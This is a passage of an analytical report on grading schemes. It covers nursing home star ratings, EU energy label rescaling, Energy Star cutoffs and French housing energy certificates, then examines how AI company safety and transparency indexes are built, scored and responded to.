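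Under the audits, homes lost stars for false coding. McKnight's reported that a year and a half after the audits began, homes were complaining to CMS that it had not restored their lost stars as promised. The complaints show that homes care about the penalty, but they don't show whether fewer residents now receive drugs they don't need.

The audits also cover only one entry on a long form. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) checked another entry, falls with major injury, by comparing the homes' assessments with hospital claims. Between July 2022 and June 2023, Medicare residents had 42,864 falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, according to LTCCC (2026), a group that advocates for nursing home residents. Homes left about 18,400 of them off the assessments that CMS uses to calculate fall rates. If two homes each have seven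 such falls in a year, and one records all seven while the other records four, as the average home would, the second home looks much safer.

For-profit, chain-owned and large nursing homes left out the most falls, and the share missing ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC, according to LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). Some omissions may be carelessness, but homes have no reason to correct a mistake that improves their score. Home health agencies did worse, leaving out more than half of such falls, according to HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*.

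CMS could count these falls from hospital claims, which the nursing home does not write. An AI grader could likewise check a developer's list of incidents against reports from the developer's customers.

The stars still carry some information. When the inspector general used claims to count falls, homes with lower ratings had more of them, according to AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*. But the most generous scores are still for quality measures. In the sample of 13,641 homes in *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*, 51 percent had four or five stars for quality measures, compared with 33 percent each for inspections and staffing.

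## Energy labels, from A+++ back to A

Since the 1990s, refrigerators, washing machines and other household appliances sold in the European Union have carried an energy label with colored bars that run from a green A to a red G. Manufacturers improved their products until nearly all of them had top grades. The EU first added grades above A, then in 2021 went back to A to G and set the cutoffs so high that almost nothing earned an A. The EU calls this rescaling.

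### How A+ became the lowest grade

The EU adopted the energy label in 1992, and refrigerators had to carry it from January 1995. A refrigerator's class depends on how much electricity it uses compared with a reference amount for its type and size. Suppose a large refrigerator uses 250 kilowatt-hours a year against a reference of 500, and a small one uses 150 against a reference of 200. The large one gets the better class, although it adds more to the electricity bill. The label also shows annual consumption, so a buyer who looks beyond the letter grade can see this.

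By the early 2000s an A no longer separated good refrigerators from ordinary ones, so the EU added A+ and A++ grades for refrigerators. In 2010 it added A+++ and extended the plus grades to other appliances. The paper *Revising EU energy label* describes this as a last-minute decision that consumer and green groups criticized and that did not satisfy the industry.

Meanwhile, separate EU rules on minimum efficiency were removing the worst appliances from sale. *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021) explains that after 2014, shops could no longer sell new refrigerators below A+. The label still showed classes A to D, although no new refrigerator could be in them, and every refrigerator on sale had a green bar. A+ sounded excellent, but it was the lowest class of new refrigerator that shops could legally sell.

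By February 2021 more than 90 percent of labeled products were A+, A++ or A+++, according to Kadri Simson, the EU's energy commissioner, quoted by Cedrec. The European consumer federation BEUC (2017) had argued that the old label worked because it gave shoppers one clear message, "buy A", and that the plus classes had weakened it.

### The rule that keeps A empty

Regulation 2017/1369, the law behind the current label, brought back the plain A to G scale. When the European Commission introduces or rescales a label, it must expect no product to earn an A at the start and estimate that most models will need at least ten years to get there. The European Commission (2020) also planned to leave B and C nearly empty to give manufacturers something to aim for.

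In March 2021, shops had 14 working days to switch to the new labels for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and electronic displays. A refrigerator rated A+++ could become a B, a C or even an F with no change to the machine.

Böning, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions*, tracked refrigerators and freezers at online retailers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. Of the 1,059 models with old labels, 559 were rated A++. Of the 1,117 models with new labels, 34 were rated A to C, 130 D, 380 E, 511 F and 62 G. Most of the old A++ models, which had looked alike to shoppers, became E or F.

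The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) has the newest figures on how the scale has worked over time. Refrigerators, dishwashers and light sources have spread across the classes roughly as planned, but 90 percent of registered washing machine models had an A within six years of the 2019 review that set their new cutoffs. Electronic displays have the opposite problem, with 25 percent of models in G, perhaps because people want large, sharp screens. These are shares of models, not sales, which manufacturers do not have to report.

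If the washing machines crowded into the top grade actually use less electricity, they have earned it, and the crowding is not grade inflation. But an A doesn't help shoppers much when nine models in ten have one, and the EU cannot replace the scale quickly. The reviews behind the 2021 labels took four to five years to produce a published rule, and shops put the labels up two years later. At that pace, the EU would need six or seven years to reset a scale that manufacturers took six years to fill.

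Other products have not yet had their first reset. The law set a deadline of August 2023 for most of them, but by June 2026 the Commission had revised only six of the 15 labels, and ovens and air conditioners were not among them. AI models improve much faster than washing machines, so anyone who grades their capabilities or safety on a fixed scale would need to set the date of the next reset in advance.

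### What the letters do to buyers' choices

*Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice* (Heinzle and Wüstenhagen, 2012) reports an experiment, run before the plus classes reached the shops, in which people in Germany chose between hypothetical televisions. One group saw the A to G scale and the other saw a scale with A+, A++ and A+++ added. Energy efficiency mattered less to the group that saw the plus classes. The groups had only 90 and 97 people, and the new scale was unfamiliar at the time, which may explain part of the difference.

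Faure and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2018 with 1,099 German adults. Participants imagined that their refrigerator had broken down and chose six times between two replacements that differed in price, size, warranty, customer rating and energy class. One group saw the old labels, a second saw the rescaled labels and a third saw both. Refrigerators rated A+, A++ and A+++ on the old labels were rated G, E and B on the rescaled ones.

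| Amount people would pay over the lowest class | Old label | New label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle class (A++ or E) | €116 | €116 | €116 |
| Top class (A+++ or B) | €331 | €564 | €331 |

The new scale raised the value people placed on the best refrigerators by €233, but not on the middle ones. Faure and colleagues suggest that it showed people that the old A+ was the bottom of the market, and that the colors helped because only the top refrigerators were still green. When people saw both labels, the gain disappeared. Any grader that changes its scale could face the same problem, because old and new grades tend to circulate together for a while.

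The comparison between groups is more reliable than the euro amounts. People spend freely when the money isn't real, and €564 is a lot to pay for a letter grade on refrigerators priced between €250 and €850 in the experiment.

Sales data show a more modest effect. Böning and colleagues compared purchases in the six months before and after the change, leaving out a 12-week transition. They counted only models on sale in both periods, so only the labels differed. The share of purchases going to models rated F or G on the new label fell by about 10 percentage points. Changes in the other classes were not statistically significant, whereas the experiment had predicted more purchases in the top classes. One reason for the difference may be that shops had very few A, B or C models to sell. The results are preliminary, the data do not record which label a buyer saw, and the pandemic was also changing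 who shopped online.

*How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) examines how much electricity the new labels saved, using refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022. Adjusted for size and features, the average refrigerator sold in December 2022 used 3.3 to 4.2 percent less electricity than the average one sold in March 2021. The paper does not attribute this drop to the labels, and stricter minimum standards took effect on the same day as the new scale.

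To isolate the effect of the labels, the study models how buyers trade off price, features and running costs, and simulates three policies. The first puts the new labels on the refrigerators on sale in February 2021, the last month of the old scale. The second bans classes F and G and assumes that manufacturers replace those models with new ones in class E. The third taxes refrigerators with above-average consumption and subsidizes the rest, by enough to offset buyers' tendency to undervalue future electricity costs. The table shows the fall in the average electricity use of the refrigerators sold under each policy.

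| Country | New labels | Ban on F and G | Tax and subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Belgium | 1.8% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| France | 0.7% | 15.5% | 3.4% |

The ban saves several times as much electricity as the labels, but it also raises prices by 6.4 to 9.4 percent because it removes the cheapest models. The simulation of the labels covers only user choice, not anything manufacturers did to earn a better letter, so it probably understates the labels' total effect.

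The European Commission estimates that minimum standards and labels together cut the average household's energy bills by about €317 in 2024, and it attributes 27 percent of that, about €86, to the labels. That is a real benefit, but much smaller than surveys would suggest. In a 2024 EU poll, 75 percent of people said the label directly influenced which appliances they bought.

### Does the letter crowd out the numbers?

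A simple grade might help people who would otherwise ignore energy use, but it might also distract people who would have read the details. American refrigerators are a good test because they can carry two kinds of label. The mandatory EnergyGuide label gives an estimated running cost, while the voluntary Energy Star, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), is a mark that a product either has or lacks.

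Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, found that some buyers pay attention to running costs and local electricity prices and ignore the Energy Star label. Others rely on the label and ignore running costs, and they will pay far more for it than it is likely to save them. A large share ignores both. The label helps buyers who rely on it if they would otherwise have ignored energy use, but leaves them worse off if they would otherwise have worked out the running cost.

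The European letter poses the same risk, because a better class does not always save money. In the German sales data of Doganoglu and colleagues, the average class C refrigerator cost €151 more to buy than the average class G one, but €312 less once 15 years of electricity were included. In Belgium it cost €176 more to buy and €7 less with electricity included. These averages mix refrigerators of different sizes, but a buyer who looks only at the letter would expect the same savings in both countries.

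One remedy is to print the annual energy cost next to the letter. Faure and colleagues cite a German experiment in which adding this cost to the EU label led more people to choose efficient refrigerators. They also cite an Italian field experiment in which shoppers made nearly the best possible choices from the letter alone, so the size of the problem is in dispute.

### How manufacturers respond to a cutoff

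Manufacturers respond more strongly than buyers do. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, examined full-size refrigerators on the American market from 2003 to 2011. To earn the Energy Star, a refrigerator had to use at least 10 percent less electricity than the federal limit until 2004, then 15 percent less, and 20 percent less from April 2008.

Most models either just met the legal limit or just earned the Energy Star, as one would expect with cutoffs. Few went beyond the star's requirement unless the EPA had announced a tougher one. Houde suggests that firms may also hold back innovations so that the regulator does not learn how much more it could require.

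The EPA usually gave a year's notice before it raised the requirement. Within that year, manufacturers launched models that met the new requirement, and they discontinued those that lost the star. Models then clustered at the new cutoff, as restaurant scores did when Louisville changed the cutoff for an A, but here the products themselves changed. Models that earned the star under the 2008 requirement used an average of 504 kilowatt-hours a year, down from 538 under the 2004 requirement, although they were slightly larger.

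The 2008 change also made it possible to estimate the star's value. At the retailer that supplied the sales data, 1,193 of 2,752 models lost the star that April without any physical change. Their list prices fell by 1.7 to 5.9 percent relative to other refrigerators, and the prices shoppers paid fell by 0.9 to 2.9 percent. Two other comparisons gave similar results, and Houde estimates that the star is worth 1 to 6 percent of the price.

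Manufacturers also used the star to sell other features. Of the models that met the 2008 requirement, 25 percent had a stainless steel finish, compared with 9 percent of those that never earned a star. Buyers who cared about the star therefore tended to choose more expensive refrigerators. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, Houde warns that when manufacturers have market power, a simple certification can crowd out the highest quality.

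A label with seven classes leaves fewer products far from a cutoff than a label with a single star, and keeping class A empty at first gives even the best manufacturers a higher class to aim for. The European Commission cites research on the EU label in which more producers gradually offered products in the higher classes, and competition among them pushed prices down. Labels should produce this response from providers, but the same response also filled the top classes of the washing machine scale.

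### Who checks the letter

Manufacturers assign energy classes to their own appliances and enter them in an EU database that now holds about two million models. Only boilers need a certificate from an outside body. National authorities are supposed to catch false claims, but a laboratory test usually costs between €1,000 and €10,000 per model. By the end of 2025 the authorities had recorded 3,147 in-depth inspections since 2017, roughly one for every 640 models in the database, and had found a violation in 57 percent of them.

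In a joint EU project covering products such as air conditioners, tumble dryers and water heaters, laboratories tested 265 products and found that 43 percent missed their declared energy performance by more than the permitted tolerance. The rate across the market is probably much lower, because inspectors choose products they already suspect, but too few products are checked for anyone to know what it is.

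The United States has had similar trouble with its Energy Star label. For most of the program's history, a manufacturer could certify its products by sending the EPA a list. After government investigators found the program too lenient, the EPA began requiring independent testing for some products in 2010. That year several refrigerators lost the label because a flawed test had made their electricity use look lower than it was.

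A correct letter also has to reach buyers before they pay. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) notes that manufacturers usually put a printed label in the box with each appliance, so many customers see it only after the purchase. Online shops could solve this by showing the label on the product page. But when officials checked 36 shops in seven countries in January 2026, they found that the shops often failed to show labels clearly at key points in the purchase, according to The Brussels Times' *Energy labels missing from EU retailers’ pages, less efficient products affected* (2026).

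### The vacuum cleaner with an empty bag

A manufacturer can also follow the official test exactly and still get a misleading letter. When the EU introduced energy labels for vacuum cleaners in September 2014, laboratories tested the machines with an empty bag or dust container. Dyson, a British company that makes bagless cleaners, sued the Commission, arguing that many cleaners with bags lose suction as the bag fills, so a test with an empty bag overrated its competitors' machines.

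The Commission defended the test by arguing that laboratories could not yet reproduce results reliably with a partly filled container. The EU's General Court accepted that argument in 2015, but the EU's highest court overturned the ruling in 2017. The law required the label to show energy consumption during use, so the test had to come as close as possible to real conditions. In November 2018 the General Court annulled the whole label. Eight years later the Commission is still preparing a replacement.

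Both sides had a point, because a test that gives different results in different laboratories can't support a grade, and a test that everyone can repeat may measure something buyers don't care about. Washing machines have a milder version of the second problem. Their class depends on a single "eco" program, so a household that prefers a quick, hot wash will use more electricity than the label indicates. Testing an AI agent on short, tidy tasks is much like testing a vacuum cleaner with an empty bag, because the agent's real work may be long and messy.

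### Homes that are too inefficient to rent

EU countries also require energy certificates for homes that are for sale or rent. France grades homes from A to G, and the grade has had legal force since 2021. A climate law passed that year barred landlords in mainland France from signing new leases on G homes from January 2025, with F homes to follow in 2028 and E homes in 2034. A small difference in a home's score can now determine whether its owner may sign a new lease.

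The owner chooses and pays the assessor, who records the walls, windows, heating and ventilation. A formula uses these details to estimate energy consumption, without measuring what the household actually uses. When documents are missing, the formula uses typical values for the building's age, which may make the rating too high or too low. A study for the French government's economic advisory council compared certificates with bank records of households' energy spending. The difference between the best-rated and worst-rated homes was much smaller than the certificates implied, partly because people in drafty homes heat them less.

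Home energy scores in France cluster just on the better side of the cutoffs between letters. The economists Matthew Collins and John Curtis found the same pattern in Ireland in 2018, before any letter there could stop an owner from renting. As with restaurant scores, the clusters could come from owners improving their homes just enough to avoid a G. But an assessor who wants repeat business could also move a home from G to F by recording slightly thicker insulation than it has. In 2025 the French government tightened its supervision of assessors to deal with false certificates.

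The government can also move homes across a cutoff by changing the formula, even if no one renovates them. The French formula multiplies the electricity a home uses by a factor that reflects the energy needed to generate it, and in January 2026 the government cut that factor from 2.3 to 1.9. An all-electric home with an estimated use of 200 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year went from a score of 460, a G, to 380, an F, so its owner could rent it out again. The government expected the change to lift about 850,000 homes out of the two lowest classes. It had technical reasons for the change, since the old factor penalized electric heating in a country that uses little fossil fuel to generate power, but it was also under pressure from landlords who could no longer sign leases.

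## Report cards on AI companies

The best-known grades for AI companies are in the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since December 2024. A panel of experts reads the evidence and decides which letter each company deserves, whereas restaurant scores and energy classes come from formulas. Companies have disclosed more about their safety practices over that time, but it is hard to tell how much of this the grades caused. The four highest-ranked companies have also weakened their promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous.

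### How evidence becomes a letter

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which it groups into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What the experts look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and who checks those tests |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), privacy, serious incidents, military use |
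| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's published plan for managing severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published rules for models, incident reports, voluntary pledges, stance on regulation |

The institute's staff collect the evidence, mostly from what the companies publish, along with news reports and benchmark results. They also email each company a survey, which in 2026 had 35 questions about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they use their models internally. The staff sort the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain and send the sheets to seven outside experts on AI and its governance.

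Each expert gives every company a letter in the domains that match their expertise. A short guide describes what each letter means. In governance, an A requires clear, enforceable accountability at all levels, and an F means there is no credible system. The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.

The institute then converts the letters to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, averages the six domains, and converts the result back into a letter. The published scores show that it rounds down, so a company needs 2.7 for a B-.

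Every domain counts equally, so an indicator in a domain with few indicators usually counts for more. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. If an expert weighs the indicators within each domain evenly, whistleblowing makes up 12.5 percent of the overall score, while the four benchmarks of how safely a company's models behave make up 7.4 percent. A developer that only wanted a better grade might do well to start with its whistleblowing policy.

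Companies report much of the evidence themselves. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Companies also choose what to disclose, so a low grade can mean that a company does little about safety or that it publishes little. The institute leaves some important practices out of the grade, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely publish anything about them.

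### Four editions of grades

The table gives the July 2026 results. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
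| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies, and the institute has added others since.

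| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
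| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

No company has ever scored above a C+ overall, or above a D+ in Existential Safety. The average score of all graded companies was 1.25 in the first edition, 1.56 in the third (December 2025) and 1.27 in the fourth (July 2026). Much of the latest drop comes from adding Mistral, which scored lowest, and from large falls at xAI and DeepSeek. The six companies graded in every edition averaged 1.25, 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63, so they are still ahead of where they began. But of the eight companies graded in both the third and fourth editions, only Meta improved, and the other seven slipped.

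Part of any change in grades between editions comes from changes in the indicators and the expert panel. The first edition had 42 indicators, including carbon offsets and mission statements, and the second had 33. Only four experts (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have served on all four panels.

DeepSeek's score from the Future of Life Institute nearly tripled between July and December 2025, from 0.37 to 1.02, then more than halved in July 2026. In its July 2025 report, the institute had called its own method "rather Western-centric" because it rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies. For the December edition, the institute added an explanation of Chinese regulation to the grading sheets, and Yi Zeng, an AI professor in Beijing, joined the panel. DeepSeek and Z.ai both rose by at least half a point, more than any other company.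 Both fell in July 2026, although Zeng was still on the panel and the sheets still included the explanation. DeepSeek has never answered the institute's survey, and its safety practices are unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

### What the letters hide

Anthropic has been just short of a B- for three editions in a row, and in July 2026 it missed by 0.04. One step up in one domain, such as from a B to a B+ in governance, would have been enough, since it adds about 0.05 to the overall score. In the cutoff example at the start of this report, a provider that close to the next grade has the strongest reason to improve. Anthropic may not value the letter much, or it may not know what would earn it. The second explanation is plausible because it is harder to aim for a grade set by a panel that can change its weights than for one set by a fixed formula.

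OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03. If six experts graded each of the six domains, lowering four of their 36 grades by one step would reduce the overall score by that much. Between the two editions, the institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and the panel changed. OpenAI's grades rose in two domains and fell in three. The lower overall grade does not show that OpenAI became less careful. The difference is so small that the institute's own report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

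The institute rounds scores down to a letter grade. If it rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would move up a step. Anthropic would have a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. One of the institute's key findings, that the United States, China and Europe each have a failing company, would no longer hold, even though the evidence would be the same.

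An overall grade can also stay the same while the domain grades change. Anthropic had a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, but according to the domain grades that the Future of Life Institute published in December, it had improved in four domains and declined in two. Like the federal hospital stars, the overall grade averages strong and weak areas, in this case a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for plans to control very advanced AI. A reader who cares mainly about those plans will learn more from the domain grade than from the overall grade.

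Outsiders can't check how much the experts agree, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Its summary of their comments suggests that they sometimes differ a good deal. Some experts found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that no one had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at those companies. Publishing the spread of grades without naming the experts would show readers which differences between companies are larger than the differences between experts.

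Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the expert panelists share its concerns. This probably lowers every company's grade for Existential Safety, where some panelists doubt that the industry's main research approaches can work at all, but it is less likely to affect the companies' ranking. An indicator that the institute added in December 2025 is more awkward. It records whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) until scientists agree it is safe. Among the nine companies, only Z.ai's chief executive had signed. Signing reflects a company's views but is hardly evidence of how safe its models are.

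### Changes that followed the grades

Answering the survey is the clearest response to the Index, because no law requires it.

| Edition | Questions | Companies that answered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 85 | xAI and Zhipu AI (2 of 6) |
| July 2025 | 34 | OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (3 of 7) |
| December 2025 | 34 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (5 of 8) |
| July 2026 | 35 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (5 of 9) |

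In the first round OpenAI declined to take part, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed the institute to documents they had already published. All four now answer the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, sees this as a sign that companies care, and told Axios that the survey was already affecting their internal discussions, though he has an interest in saying so. The survey also became much shorter after the first edition, which made it easier to answer.

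Answering the experts' questions raises a company's grade only slightly. In the first edition, a company that did not engage lost one step in a single domain, or about 0.05 points overall. Answering has since become one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. Companies may answer because they would rather give their own account than have the experts judge them on press reports.

Some of the answers are informative. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. A company trying only to improve its grade would probably not have volunteered that.

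Safety frameworks are weaker evidence that grades change what developers do. When the first grades came out, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one. Meta and xAI, which received an F and a D-, have since done so, but all six companies in that edition had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the grades, to publish frameworks by February 2025. The five companies have since published fuller versions, which the institute itself links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

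In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai to release the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. A year and two editions of the report card later, Z.ai had not done so. Mistral, which had made the same promise, had not published a framework either, nor had Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had made no such promise. All five companies with a published framework are American or American-owned, and none of the other four is. American law and the American press could both explain that pattern, so the pattern doesn't show which of the two mattered.

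The best evidence that the Index changed something comes from whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, which it did after news reports about contracts that barred departing staff from criticizing it. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs too. By December, Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish a version soon, and by early 2026 it had.

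California's new AI law came into force at about the same time. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. That could explain why Anthropic would write or revise a whistleblowing policy in early 2026, but it explains less well why the company would publish one, since the provisions the institute cites cover protection and internal channels. European guidelines that Anthropic signed suggest publishing these policies on company websites. Google signed them too, but its policy was still not public in July 2026.

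Of the four companies that got this advice, only the one with the highest grade published a policy. Google described its policy in its survey answers, and Tegmark cited this as an improvement in an interview for *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025). Meta is writing new procedures for reporting AI risks, but its existing whistleblower policy is available only to the people it covers. xAI has no public policy. Grades may work better on companies that already have a reputation for safety to protect.

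The content of the policies still needs improvement. The institute scored them from 0 to 10 on 29 features, and Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. All three scored zero on monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ends and on having an outside body certify the system. Meta had the fourth-best score, 4.7, but the panel marked it down for enforcing a contract that bars a former employee from criticizing the company. It is easy to check whether a company has published a good policy, but harder to check whether the company follows it.

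A change of leadership may also explain Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth. The panel noticed the company's attitude to AI risk changing after the reshuffle. Meta answered the survey for the first time, published a more detailed safety framework and promised to describe publicly how its models should behave. The new managers might have done this without the Index, although an F and two D's may have helped them argue for it.

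### Weaker promises and unhappy companies

The institute's 2026 report puts most emphasis on its panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic replaced its promise to stop on its own with a promise to consider stopping, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Russell said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so."

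The grades hardly reflect this retreat. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet the panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade in that domain. Anthropic's document was the most detailed, with definitions, risk levels and outside reviews. A more detailed document can do better on most indicators even if it weakens the promise that would bind the company in an emergency.

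Competition gives the companies a much stronger incentive than the Index does. A company that believes a pause would hand the lead to a rival would rather accept a lower grade than pause. The rivals also weakened their promises together, so none of them lost its place at the top of the rankings. Axios made the retreat its headline, but it got the story from the written findings, and a reader who saw only the grades would have missed it.

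Safety testing also shows little sign of steady progress. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants to measure how much AI helps people with dangerous biological work. A year later it reported that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it examined. A company may have tested a different model, but if grades were raising standards, these trials should have become more common.

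xAI had answered the survey in each of the first three editions and never earned more than a D. In 2026 it did not answer, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Its grades dropped in the two domains that depend most on disclosure, from a D to an F in governance and from a C to a D in information sharing. The panel also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Nobody outside xAI can say how much of the fall reflects worse practices and how much reflects silence. Unlike Leapfrog, which now leaves hospitals without a grade if they don't take part in its survey, the institute grades silent companies on public evidence, so xAI could not avoid its F by staying out.

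Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. The objection has some merit. In the first edition, the experts criticized Meta for releasing its models this way, because people who download them can remove the safeguards. People disagree about whether that harm outweighs the benefit of letting outsiders inspect a model, and the grade reflects one side of that dispute. But Mistral could release open models and still publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

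OpenAI's grade for Current Harms fell from a B to a C- between July and December 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) attributed the lower scores in this domain largely to incidents involving ChatGPT, and the experts advised OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. OpenAI's grade then rose to a C. Lawsuits over the same incidents were also putting pressure on the company, so it would be hard to credit a change in its behavior to the Index.

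### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A grader could test its effect more directly by asking companies for information, publishing scores, and then counting what they disclose next time. The closest example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can build many products on. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched the index in October 2023. It gives a developer one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets, such as whether it discloses what it pays the people who label its training data. The ten developers in the first edition averaged 37 points.

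In May 2024 the researchers scored developers again on the same 100 indicators, this time asking them to submit reports, which could include information they had not made public before. The average score rose to 58. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the researchers published it. If each of these disclosures earned a point, the average would have been about 41 without them, so developers had become only slightly more open on their own in the seven months after the first scores came out. Most of the gain came when the researchers asked specific questions and planned to publish the answers.

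This is better evidence than the Safety Index offers, because the indicators stayed the same and the researchers counted what was new. But there was no comparison group of ungraded developers. The second edition also covered 14 developers that volunteered to file a report, and volunteers tend to be more open than the industry as a whole.

The average score fell from about 58 in 2024 to 40 in the third edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues published in December 2025. Companies graded in both editions account for roughly a third of that fall. Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition had also been in the 2024 edition, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22, while the five developers no longer on the list had averaged about 63. The researchers also changed the indicators between the two editions.

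Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95. Without Meta and Mistral, the other seven companies scored in both years had a slightly higher average in 2025 than in 2024. Any comparison is rough because the 2025 edition added new indicators, including questions about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. Scoring the nine companies on only the questions that appear in both editions could settle whether openness declined generally. For now, the scores are better evidence of a large fall in openness at two companies than of a general decline.

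Wan and colleagues noticed that the big American developers ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. This explanation would also fit the Safety Index, where the top three companies gained most of their points early and their scores have barely changed since December 2025. xAI, which got 14 points in one index and an F in the other, is evidently not very concerned about a low score.

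Transparency is also only part of safety. A company could earn full marks for transparency by revealing everything about a dangerous model. Disclosure helps mainly by letting other people find problems, so a developer that discloses more in response to a transparency score has not necessarily made its model safer.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. It examines how a company identifies risks, how it decides which levels of risk are acceptable, what it will do when a model reaches them, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute borrowed these four headings for the framework domain of its Safety Index. In July 2025 the institute gave its panel SaferAI's own assessments. The panel now does its own scoring but still uses evidence from SaferAI. Agreement between the two graders about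 a company is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, as with the hospital ratings that share federal data.

SaferAI rates companies' written frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It can revise a rating when a company rewrites its framework, so its ratings are a useful check on changes such as the weaker promises to pause. They cannot show whether a company would keep a promise under pressure.

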